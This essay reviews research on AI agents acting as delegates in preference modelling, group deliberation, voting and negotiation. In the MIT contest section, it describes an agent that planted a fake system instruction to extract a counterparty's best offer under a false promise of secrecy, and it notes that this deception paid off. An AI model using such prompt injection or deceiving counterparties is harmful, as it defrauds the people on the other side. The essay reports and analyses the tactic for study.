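Manning and Horton's three agents reproduce the share of people who choose each option, but none of them is a copy of a particular person. If 38% of people give up 25 tokens to help the other player, it could be that 38% always do so and the rest never do, or that everyone does so 38% of the time. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but a delegate that copies one person would always or never give up the tokens in the first case, and would give them up 38% of the time in the second.

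A designer who wants an agent to copy Ann's own mix has to measure it. Suppose she can choose between 600 for herself with 200 for a stranger, and 500 each. Under Charness and Rabin's function, the first option scores 600 − 400ρ and the second 500, so she picks the equal split if ρ is above 0.25. If the equal split is only 450 each, she picks it if ρ is above 0.375. If she accepts 500 each but refuses 450 each, her ρ is between 0.25 and 0.375.

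Like the simpler formula with a single weight, this function can't explain why Ann keeps $7, because it predicts that she either keeps everything or splits evenly, apart from ties. Economists often use a more flexible family of functions, called CES (constant elasticity of substitution), which allows for choices in between. One member of the family scores an outcome as own^0.7 × other^0.3, and its best split of $10 is exactly $7 and $3. It also predicts that if the experimenter doubles every dollar Ann gives away, she will still keep $7 and the stranger will get $6. Other members of the family also predict the $7 in the original choice but make different predictions when the dollars are doubled, so one choice isn't enough to identify Ann's weights.

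Several choices at different prices might reveal a person's mix of self-interest and fairness. *Heterogeneity in Altruistic Distributional Preferences between Individuals and Subject Pools* describes an experiment by the economists James Andreoni and John Miller in which 176 students each made 8 to 11 dictator choices, with a different cost of giving each time. Fewer than 2% of the students made choices that no well-behaved utility function could explain. The researchers could then classify students as selfish, egalitarian or utilitarian (total-maximizing). About ten questions of this kind would take a person a few minutes.

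It isn't clear that a model given a person's preference weights would act on them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, wrote 24 profiles that described in words how much an agent should value its own money, other people's money, equality and the environment. They gave these to three open models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, and had them play three games about shared resources against a partner whose rule they knew. They then estimated the weights that best explained the play, using a utility function much like the one above. An agent might contribute little because it is selfish or because it fails to look ahead, so they estimated its planning errors at the same time.

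The recovered weights broadly reflected the profiles, but they varied by model, game and motive. The same models also answered 15 standard choice tasks, including dictator-style allocations, but weights estimated from those answers didn't consistently predict play in the games. Weights and planning habits estimated from one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others.

The study suggests that a designer who measures Ann's weights and writes them into a delegate should test the delegate in the kind of situation it will face. The delegate might divide $10 exactly as Ann does and still handle repeated dealings with a supplier quite differently than she would. The study is about language models, so it doesn't show that Ann's dictator choices would fail to predict her own behavior.

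## AI representatives in group decisions

A delegate that votes or argues in a group affects the result only through the procedure that combines everyone's contributions. A small difference between what the delegate says and what the person would have said may therefore reverse the decision, while a large one may leave it unchanged. For this reason, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge an agent by what the group decides when the agent takes a member's place (*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, 2025).

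### Representation as an equivalent outcome

The setting is a group whose members have preferences about the possible decisions. A procedure takes in what the members say or choose, perhaps over several steps, and turns it into one decision. The procedure could be a show of hands or a mediator who keeps redrafting a statement. An agent then takes over some or all of one member's part in the procedure.

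To compare the results, Jarrett and colleagues give each decision a payoff for each member, meaning how much that member likes it. The agent is a good representative if the expected payoffs stay the same:

representation gap = the largest difference between the expected payoffs with the member and with the agent, over all the procedures and payoff functions under consideration.

A gap of 0 is perfect. Because the formula takes the largest difference, an agent has to do well under every procedure on the list.

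Answer-by-answer scoring compares the agent's contributions with the person's. Jarrett and colleagues think that matching someone's words is too strict a test, since an agent can phrase an objection differently and still bring about the same decision. They also think it is too lax, because small errors can add up when each step depends on the one before. This second criticism applies only to near copies, since an exact copy always produces the same outcomes, and their proof counts exact copies as good representatives.

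Under this definition, an agent also represents its user badly if it gets a better deal than the user would have. Suppose Ann and her neighbors negotiate over a shared repair bill, and she would normally end up paying $400. An agent that gets her share down to $300 has a gap of $100, even if she is delighted with the result. The definition counts the whole group's payoffs, so an agent that keeps Ann's share at $400 but moves $100 from one neighbor's bill to another's also represents her badly.

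### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of a real procedure. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom considered a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion without seeing the others'. A fine-tuned version of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla acted as mediator and combined the opinions into a draft consensus statement. Each person then critiqued the draft, and the mediator used the critiques to revise it. The data cover 1,662 such rounds with 2,290 participants.

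The agents took over only the critique. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller Chinchilla models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 5,484 critiques by 1,828 people. They tested them on 462 other people and on questions that were not in the training data. Each agent saw the question, the draft, its person's opinion on the question, and that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. The smaller model did much worse when it was given demographic facts instead of this past writing, and adding those facts to the past writing made almost no difference.

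One person agreed with a tax on large fortunes but worried that a severe one would drive the wealthy out of the country. The response from the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model included both the agreement and the worry. The response from the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model left out the worry and described the draft as capturing the issue well.

To test whether agents could stand in for people, the researchers had the mediator write the revised statement again, using agents' critiques in place of one person's or the whole group's. They compared this version with the one based on the real critiques.

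The first comparison used a payoff model, a small model trained to predict how much each participant would agree with a statement. Agents without fine-tuning lowered the predicted agreement significantly, whether they replaced one person or everyone. The fine-tuned agents lowered it little or not at all.

In the second comparison, a much larger model, PaLM 2, judged the new statement against the original one. The ceiling was the score of the original statement judged against itself. When the untrained 1-billion-parameter model replaced one person, the new statement scored 13% below the ceiling, and the other agents did about equally well. When it replaced the whole group, the new statement scored 30% below, and the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model did notably better. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that replacing one person made so little difference because the mediator tends to ignore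 critiques that stand out from the rest.

The experiment covers less than the definition does. It used one procedure and one payoff model, so it could not look for a worst case, and it counted only the payoffs of the people whom agents had replaced. The mediator had also read every person's real opinion before any agent took part, so the draft already contained much of each person's view. A useful baseline would be the statement the mediator writes when the replaced person submits no critique. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for simulating and improving group procedures, and don't advocate using them in place of people who are accountable for a decision.

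### A vote that was never going to matter

Voting clearly shows the weakness of an outcome test. Ann, Bob and Cy are voting on whether to spend their shared savings on a garden. Ann opposes it, but her agent votes yes.

| How Bob and Cy vote | Majority rule, Ann votes no | Majority rule, agent votes yes | Unanimity, Ann votes no | Unanimity, agent votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
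| One yes, one no | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Both no | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If Bob and Cy both want the garden and the majority decides, the agent's vote against Ann's wishes doesn't change the outcome. An agent that voted at random would also pass the test.

The definition can deal with this because it covers a list of procedures. If the list includes unanimity, the agent fails in the first row. A tester could also vary the other members' votes. If Bob and Cy each independently vote yes half the time, they split in half of all cases, and under majority rule Ann's vote decides each of those. An agent that gets her vote wrong 30% of the time would then change the result in 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of decisions. With 100 other voters instead of two, Ann's vote matters less because the others split evenly only about 8% of the time. The same agent, with the same 30% error rate,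 would then change the result in about 2.4% of decisions.

A delegate's good score on group outcomes means little without knowing how often the member's vote or argument could have changed the decision. A fairer score would count only those cases. Even that score would miss part of what people want from a representative, since someone who expects to lose may still want their objection on the record.

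### Models that vote in people's place

In real elections, AI votes can produce group results close to those of human voters even when individual ballots hardly match. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, had language models vote as real people, based on survey data about each person. In American presidential elections, with two candidates, the models' choices matched the people's 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, a Swiss town where residents vote on which local projects to fund, they matched 28% on a practice ballot and 5.7% on the real one, using a measure that compares options two at a time. The six language models, which included GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1, are now old.

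The match between the winning projects was much better, averaging about 70% under two rules designed to represent voters proportionally. One of these, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's share only on projects they voted for. Majumdar and colleagues see this as good news for AI representation, because a fair voting rule can reduce the effect of the models' mistakes on the outcome.

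The 70% may reflect the voting rule more than the agents, as in the garden vote. Under equal shares, cheap projects need very little support to win, and when 80% of voters abstained, 84% of the winning projects still won. A rule this stable would give nearly the same result for many different sets of ballots. However, the agents recovered more of the lost result when they stood in for people likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in politics, than when they stood in for randomly chosen voters, which is some evidence in their favor.

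Errors are a bigger problem when they all point the same way. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model profiles of Americans who had reported their votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. The profiles contained race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and Claude's prediction of the overall Democratic share was off by only 3.1 points. But Claude's prediction was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women.

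Such errors can be lopsided. If Claude was wrong about 15 of every 100 men, a shift of 10.6 points means that it counted about 13 Democratic voters as Republican and only about 2 Republican voters as Democratic. Repeating the question didn't correct the errors, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

Qi and colleagues found that removing gender from the voter profiles given to Claude cut its largest error for men or women in 2020 by 42%, with no significant drop in accuracy. When they removed race, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share of Black voters, which had been about right, became 18.5 points too low. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its error for Native American voters, from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although the data included only 89 of them.

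These profiles are close to a demographic baseline, so the study doesn't show how a delegate with richer data would vote. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned models on the choices of Brazilian volunteers, who compared pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the programs of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. The models predicted choices outside the training data better than a rule that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. They therefore learned something about where people depart from their own side, which a delegate voting on single policies would need to know. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old.

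### When every delegate sounds alike

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe how it works:

1. The agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file.
2. On a schedule that the user sets, it joins open discussions that it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion for the user.
3. It can propose a consensus statement, and it ranks all the proposals.
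4. The website picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs across all the rankings.

The user can change anything the agent wrote, and the website then recalculates the result.

By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those they wrote after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working alone began with the same phrase about "technical safety governance". A longer file on the user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

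Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete them may hold more unusual views. Wording also affects the similarity score, so the agents could have a similar style but different positions. Still, self-hosted agents running on other models scored 0.747, which suggests that the similarity isn't specific to one model.

People could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one. Users who don't object may agree with what their agent submitted, or may never have looked at it. Low and Duys add in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their account of the project, that the agent's interview with the user can steer the result. A parent whose agent asks about children's mental health online will lean toward banning social media for under-15s, but may lean the other way if the agent asks whether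 the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Similarity between agents matters more as they make up more of a group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in groups of people. With few agents, people led the group to agreement. With a middling share, agreement broke down. With a high share, groups agreed again, but on the agents' conventions. Delegates that share the same habits could have the same effect, though the agents in this study did not represent particular people. Replacing one member at a time, as in half of the consensus experiment, would not reveal this effect.

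### Does the agent hold its member's side?

How firmly an agent holds to its person's position matters when members talk before deciding or when one of them can block the decision, but it hardly matters in a secret ballot. If Ann would hold out for a smaller garden and her agent gives in after one round, the outcome changes.

Agents seem to abandon their starting answers too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took records of small groups solving a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's own answer. Of the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. With agents, the figure was 85% when the model, a version of DeepSeek, answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first. Across all 100 groups,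 agents ended with their starting answer only 35% of the time when the model answered directly and 17% when it reasoned first.

Giving up a wrong answer to a puzzle is often sensible. But when Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, the reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The agents that answered directly agreed largely because of pressure from the others. They agreed in 87% of groups when they could see each other's messages and in 31% when they couldn't.

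Agents change their positions on political questions even when they don't see what other agents say. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six simulated Korean citizens, split evenly on a policy question, discuss it for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent could see only its own past remarks, so persuasion didn't cause most of the changes. Adding one line that restated the agent's starting position sharply reduced switching in every model.

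A designer can therefore make a delegate much firmer with one sentence, but that firmness comes from the designer. Ann might drop her objection to the garden if someone showed that it would cost half as much, but never just because she was outnumbered. A line restating her position doesn't give the agent this distinction. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a real 2017 deliberation about two nuclear reactors. These agents didn't reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how they changed.

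A delegate can also err in the other direction, by exaggerating. Low and Duys warn that users might push their agents toward extreme positions to pull the result their way. Whether this works depends on the procedure. Suppose Ann wants to spend $600 on the garden and Bob and Cy want $300 each. If the group takes the average, it spends $400, and an agent that claims Ann wants $900 raises that to $500. If the group takes the middle value, it spends $300 whatever the agent claims. The exaggerating agent therefore fails the definition only under averaging, though it misstates Ann's view in both cases.

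Tests based on group outcomes can also miss agents that fail to object when they should. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), groups of agents wrote and voted on constitutional provisions, and some groups included an agent cast as a hostile power. Depending on the model, that agent voted against between 0% and 94% of the provisions. With six agents and majority rule, its vote alone could not defeat any of them, so a test based on which provisions passed could give the same score to the models at both extremes. To test whether a delegate is as firm as the person it represents, evaluators need a procedure in which one holdout can block the result and a record of when that person gave way in the same position.

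## Agents that bargain from instructions people wrote: a used-car experiment and the MIT contest

Few people who want a delegate will sit through a two-hour interview or answer 500 survey questions first. Most will type a few paragraphs about what they want and how to get it. Two studies have tested how agents bargain from such instructions, one in an experiment on selling a used car and the other in a contest that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in 2025.

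### One car and $4,000 to divide

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used car and one to sell it. The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry LE in the Chicago area, with 45,000 miles and no reported accidents. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000. Any price in between is better for both, so they have a surplus of $4,000 to divide.

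At a price of $19,500, the seller gets $1,500 more than the trade-in value and the buyer pays $2,500 less than the dealer's price. The seller therefore gets 37.5% of the surplus.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $19,500 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $22,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 |

The researchers called the instructions a "strategic playbook" and wanted them to work in many situations. They showed participants good and bad examples. Bronevetsky (2026) reports in *Agentic Interactions*, his notes on a talk by Imas, that the bad examples only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their final instructions. Their agents then bargained with other participants' agents.

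Each participant's bonus was the average gain of their two agents, divided by 1,000. If Ann's buyer agent gained $2,500 and her seller agent gained $2,200 in another sale, the average was $2,350 and she earned $2.35. An extra $100 on one of the two deals would have added five cents.

### The same goal for everyone

In ordinary bargaining, two sellers may get different prices because one needs the cash sooner or hates haggling. In this experiment, everyone had the same car, the same fallbacks and the same instruction from the researchers to gain as much surplus as possible. Participants chose only how to pursue that goal. If Ann's agent did better than Bob's, the researchers could rule out that Ann simply wanted the money more.

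This design is good for studying how people's instructions differ. But the experiment can't show whether an agent picks up its author's own greed or kindness, because the researchers had asked for selfish bargaining.

I doubt that paying people removed their preferences completely, though. The largest possible bonus was $4, and whatever one agent gained in a deal came out of another participant's bonus. Someone who felt bad about taking another person's money could write "aim for a fair price" and lose less than a dollar. Participants also played economic games, and Bronevetsky lists their behavior in those games among the strongest predictors of how well their agents did. Perhaps generous people wrote less aggressive playbooks, or perhaps people who think strategically do well at both the games and the bargaining.

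### Slightly more spread out than human bargaining

For comparison, the researchers had other people bargain over the same car themselves, in real time. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, summarized the study in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, which reports that 299 people wrote playbooks and 304 bargained themselves.

The agents' deals didn't cluster around one price, as they would have if all the agents had bargained in the same competent way. According to eLLMo, the variance of the outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents than with people. Because variance is in squared units, the standard deviation was about 8% higher. If human sellers' gains typically varied by $1,000 around their average, the agents' would vary by about $1,080. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes the spread as, "if anything", greater with agents. That hedge seems right, because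 the evidence that delegation didn't make outcomes uniform is much stronger than the evidence that it made them more unequal.

The pattern of outcomes changed more than the overall spread. An even split was the most common result among people. eLLMo reports even splits in about 35% of human deals and 14% of agents' deals, and attributes the drop to weaker norms of fairness when people aren't doing the bargaining. Impatience could also explain part of it, since people who want to finish may agree to an even split, whereas an agent loses nothing by going on for another round.

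eLLMo also reports that a meaningful share of the agents' negotiations left the seller with almost none of the surplus. A principal whose agent sells at $18,050 would have done about as well with the trade-in.

### How much depended on the author

Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so even identical playbooks would produce a range of prices. Imas and colleagues treated this randomness as the null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out first. If it accounted for all the variation in prices, it wouldn't matter who had written the instructions.

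They could test this because each agent faced many counterparties. Suppose Ann's buyer agent pays an average of $19,200 and Bob's pays an average of $20,600 to the same sellers. The gap can't be due to a lucky pairing. The researchers estimated such an average for each buyer and seller and calculated how much of the variation in outcomes these averages explain. They then calculated how much the measured traits and the text of the instructions explain, after converting the text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning).

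| Predictor | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the buyer's and the seller's instructions | about 73% |
| The text of the instructions | about 63% |
| The authors' measured traits | about 16.9% |

(The last two figures come from the researchers' slides and the first from Bronevetsky's notes.)

The three figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The agents weren't given their authors' ages or personalities, so these could affect the price only through the instructions the authors wrote. The 27% not explained by who wrote the instructions includes the model's randomness and anything specific to a particular pair of agents.

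The 73% shows that the instructions matter a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much of a person ends up in their agent. Each participant wrote one playbook for each role, so the calculation can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the playbook. Shuffling the authors' names among the playbooks would leave the figure unchanged. A playbook can be good or bad for reasons that reveal little about its author, such as an example they happened to remember.

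The 16.9% would mostly disappear after such a shuffle, so it is the better evidence that people's own traits affect how their agents do. Some of it may be chance, since a long list of traits will always explain a little in a sample of 299 people, but the researchers also can't have measured every relevant trait. To find out more, they could ask the same people to write playbooks for a different sale, such as a piano, and check whether those who did well before do well again. They can already run a weaker version of that test with the buyer and seller playbooks.

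Changing the AI model made little difference to the outcomes, according to both the slides and Bronevetsky. The models' habits could still affect the outcomes, because comparing models wouldn't reveal a habit they all share, such as conceding too easily as a seller.

### Women's agents did better as sellers

According to eLLMo, women did worse than men as sellers in the human negotiations, but agents with instructions from women did better than agents with instructions from men. Bronevetsky's notes also describe gender as having opposite effects in the two settings. Personality helped predict how well an agent did, and according to the abstract, its effects were also sometimes the reverse of those in human bargaining.

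One possible explanation is that some women hold back in person because they expect a bad reaction to a hard demand, and writing instructions for a machine removes that pressure. The agent would then do what its author would do if she felt free to, and she might consider it a better representation of her than her own bargaining. A second possible explanation, also a guess, is that women in this sample wrote more detailed playbooks, in which case the advantage would have nothing to do with how they bargain.

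Either way, the reversal is a strong reason not to treat such an agent as a copy. A digital twin of a woman who gets poor prices as a seller should get poor prices too. The agent in this experiment is a delegate with a goal and a plan, and it may be more useful to her because it doesn't bargain the way she does in person.

The experiment did not compare any one person's bargaining with their agent's, because one group wrote playbooks and another bargained. The reversal is a difference between groups, and some of the women whose agents did well may be excellent negotiators themselves.

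### Machine fluency

Imas and colleagues define "machine fluency" as the ability to get an AI agent to pursue your objective. Because everyone in the experiment had the same objective, the researchers can treat differences in agents' earnings as differences in fluency. According to the abstract, fluency varies a lot and people's traits predict it.

However, someone could get a high score by knowing how to bargain, even with a mediocre prompt, or by being good at explaining things to a language model and testing the result, even with no idea how to bargain. Comparing people's own negotiations with those of their agents would help separate the two abilities. If the best human negotiators also had the best agents, we wouldn't need a new kind of skill to explain the results.

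eLLMo goes further and assigns all of the variation that measured traits don't explain, about 83%, to machine fluency. That can't be right, because 27% of the variation isn't tied to any author. This leaves at most 56% (73 minus 17), which would also include bargaining skill, taste and luck. eLLMo sells persona prompts, so it has an interest in a large number.

It also reports that participants instructed their buyer agents more effectively than their seller agents. This may have little to do with the participants. Buyers and sellers split a fixed $4,000, so if buyers gain more on average, a simple explanation is that the model concedes too easily when it plays the seller.

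Even if fluency plays a smaller role, fairness is still a concern. If Ann's agent buys a car for $19,200 and Bob's buys the same car for $20,600, Bob has paid $1,400 more because he is worse at writing instructions. When both sides use agents, the money one person gains from better instructions is money someone else loses. Giving everyone the same standard instructions would remove this inequality, but it would also remove anything personal about how the agent bargains.

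Bronevetsky's notes forecast that as developers train models specifically to negotiate, agents may respond more to a principal's main instructions and less to how the principal expressed them, which would shrink the differences between authors. Bronevetsky adds that differences could become much larger when principals want different things, which the experiment ruled out by design.

### Specification hazard

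When a principal can't fully observe the work of the person they hired, that person may slack off. Economists call this moral hazard, and the usual remedy is to tie pay to results. That remedy doesn't work on a language model, because pay doesn't motivate it. The principal can guide the model only through the prompt, and no prompt can cover every situation.

Imas and colleagues call the resulting problem "specification hazard." The instructions are an incomplete contract, and in situations they don't cover, the agent acts on objectives that its training produced and that nobody can inspect directly. The principal's outcome then depends less on incentives and more on whether the agent's objectives happen to match the principal's.

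Suppose Ann's playbook for selling the car contains the line "be firm, but don't lose the sale". A buyer offers $18,100 and threatens to leave. Accepting fits the second half of the line, and $18,100 is better than the trade-in. Ann would have called the bluff, but she never thought to write that down. eLLMo gives a similar example, in which an agent told to "get the best deal possible" avoids conflict or closes quickly instead.

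The researchers' advice to write a rich strategy instead of fixed limits involves a trade-off. A limit such as "never sell below $19,500" is crude and will lose some good deals, but Ann can check whether the agent obeyed it. A rich strategy covers more situations, but the model has to interpret words like "firm" and "reasonable", and Fan and colleagues' lottery experiment showed how unpredictable that can be. For a real sale, I would want both a strategy and a hard limit.

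Simulation is the other protection, because the principal can see what the agent does with an instruction before any money is at stake, though it only helps with situations that come up in the simulation. It is probably also one way an author's character gets into the agent. According to a prediction in the slides, each round of revision will tie the agent's behavior more closely to its author's traits. Authors will soften the playbook if a rude transcript bothers them and leave it alone if they enjoy it.

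The experiment doesn't measure how much of the spread in outcomes is due to specification hazard. If Bob's agent gains $1,000 and Ann's gains $3,000, Bob's agent may have misread a good plan or faithfully followed a bad one. To find out which, someone would have to ask Bob to read the transcript and mark the first move he disagreed with.

### How the MIT contest worked

The used-car results show that the wording of instructions matters, but not what kind of instruction does well. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) have better evidence in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They modeled their contest on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s, in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and "nice" ones did best. The proceedings of the US National Academy of Sciences published the study in 2026.

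The contest had 278 entrants from more than 40 countries, whom the researchers found through social media, mailing lists and negotiation courses. About 31% reported considerable or extensive experience of negotiating, and about 19% had no background in computer science. Each entrant wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent, in these stages:

1. In a practice area, entrants wrote several prompts and watched the agents haggle with each other over a used lamp.
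2. Each entrant submitted one prompt to a preliminary round about the price of a used table, which they hadn't seen beforehand. There were 254 entries.
3. The researchers sent back results, and entrants had five days to revise. The practice area now included a rental contract with several terms to settle.
4. In the final round, 197 entries bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

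Every entry met every other entry twice in each of the four scenarios, once in each role. This produced 180,098 negotiations: 64,262 over the table and 38,612 in each of the other three scenarios. The same prompt had to work for buyer and seller, landlord and tenant, so entrants couldn't rely on details of the item.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Before each entry, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to base all its behavior on the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, this made agents follow the entries more closely. The instruction suits a contest between prompts, but ordinary delegate agents don't get it, so the model's own habits would probably matter more in normal use.

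Contest entrants had several goals, unlike the participants in the car experiment. The researchers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the total value both sides created, the impression it left on the counterparty, and how few messages it needed. Total value can vary only when there are several terms to trade. For example, a tenant who badly wants to move in early can accept a longer lease in exchange, which matters more to the landlord, and both sides benefit. Agents that failed to agree got nothing in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

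### Measuring warmth and dominance

The researchers had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant acting friendly and sympathetic and showing a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant acting assertive, firm or forceful and advocating for one's own interests, for instance by opening with an ambitious number or pointing to one's alternatives. The researchers stressed in the rating prompt that the two were independent, so an agent could score high on both.

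One of the researchers checked GPT-4.5's ratings by rating a random fifth of the prompts by hand. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

Under these definitions, a warm agent doesn't have to be generous, since understanding what a tenant needs also helps in charging them more. Dominance is milder than what this report calls an adversarial stance, because its definition includes hard bargaining but not bluffing or deceit. The scores also describe the prompts, and the agents might not have behaved accordingly, though the transcripts give some evidence that they did. Agents with warmer prompts asked more questions, thanked the other side more and used more positive language. Agents with more dominant prompts thanked the other side less, used less positive language and had longer conversations.

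The counterparty's satisfaction is the least solid measure. It comes from an established questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, the process and the result, but AI agents filled it in. To check the AI ratings, the researchers took transcripts of negotiations in which people had answered the questionnaire, and had an AI answer it from each person's point of view. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.576, so the AI ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones.

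### What warmth and dominance did

| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often, but the evidence is unclear |
| Value claimed in price negotiations, with failures as zero | More | More |
| Points in contract negotiations, with failures included | More | No significant effect |
| Points in contract negotiations that ended in a deal | Fewer | More |
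| Counterparty's satisfaction | Higher | No significant effect |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached a deal more often. Among contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and their advantage in total value disappeared.

The arithmetic behind this is simple:

average value claimed = share of negotiations that end in a deal × average value per deal.

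In the chair negotiations, agents reached a deal 68% of the time and claimed $27.64 on average, counting failed negotiations as zero, so a completed deal was worth about $41 to each side. If a friendlier prompt raised the deal rate to 78% without changing the average value of a deal, the agent would gain about $4 more per negotiation. A tougher prompt that left the deal rate at 68% would need to gain about $6 more per deal to match that. If toughness lowered the deal rate to 58%, it would need about $14 more per deal.

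Although every entry used the same model to negotiate over the same chair, deal rates ranged from 40% to 86%, and the average value claimed ranged from $9.80 to $49.13.

Dominance is harder to interpret. Dominant agents claimed more value in the price negotiations, even with the failures included. Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominance increases the risk of failure, but they report no significant effects of dominance on anything except value claiming. Their case for the risk is partly that dominant agents had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal. But agents that can't agree will keep talking, so the long conversations may be a result of the disagreement rather than a cause of the failure.

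Entrants chose how warm or dominant to make their agents, and people who think to write about empathy may also write clearer prompts in general. Entering a warm and a cold version of the same prompt, otherwise identical, would show whether warmth itself makes a difference.

### Four entries

Some entries show the difference between an agent's manner and its goal better than the averages do. MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent named "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, and it failed to reach so many deals that it also struggled to claim value, which it was built to do.

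"Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, to think of itself as a therapist, and to use whatever it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and satisfying the other side. Its manner was kind, but its goal was as self-interested as the ruthless agent's. A counterparty might feel well treated and still pay more than necessary.

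"Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which means hiding a command for another AI system inside an ordinary message. It sent a fake system instruction that asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and falsely promised that Inject+Voss couldn't see them. If the other agent later proposed anything worse than its own stated best, Inject+Voss replied, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it was in the bottom 12% at satisfying counterparties, which hurt its overall ranking.

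The overall winner was "NegoMate". Its prompt told the agent to work out its role, its priorities, its walk-away point and the other side's likely aims before speaking, and to keep these notes hidden. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked near the top in total value created, and had the second most satisfied counterparties of any agent.

### Whether a hard line paid

The average results support assertive bargaining but give little support to hostility. An agent could get a better price by opening high, holding its position and mentioning its alternatives, while rudeness seems to have done more harm than good. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, found no clear effect of aggressive instructions.

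Inject+Voss lied to its counterparties and got some of the best prices in the contest. It ranked lower only because the researchers also counted the other side's satisfaction. Someone selling one chair to a stranger may not care about that score, and would have good reason to want this agent. The trick works only if the counterparty obeys commands from the side it is bargaining with. GPT-4o mini often did, and newer models may be harder to fool, but nothing in the contest suggests that honesty alone is enough to win.

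The finding about ruthlessness also depends on the other side being able to leave. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A buyer who would otherwise have to pay a dealer $30,000 for the Camry still has good reason to put up with a rude agent asking $24,000. The contest's negotiations were also all one-time encounters, so nobody could later punish a cheat or return to a pleasant seller.

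Walsh reports that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Among the 157 people with entries in both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant after the preliminary results, and the researchers suspect competitive pressure. This counts against the idea that instructions transmit a person's character. The entrants' characters presumably stayed the same between rounds, while their prompts changed because they had new ideas about what wins or had seen what others were doing.

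In both studies, the agents' hard bargaining came from the instructions people wrote, which reflected a mixture of the writers' traits, skill and theories of bargaining. Neither study shows how much came from the writers' own manner. This would be fairly easy to test with the MIT method. Each entrant could negotiate over the chair in writing before designing an agent, and GPT-4.5 could rate the entrant's messages for warmth and dominance on the same scales as the prompt. A high correlation across people would mean that gentle people write gentle agents. After the reversal in the car experiment, I doubt the correlation would be high.

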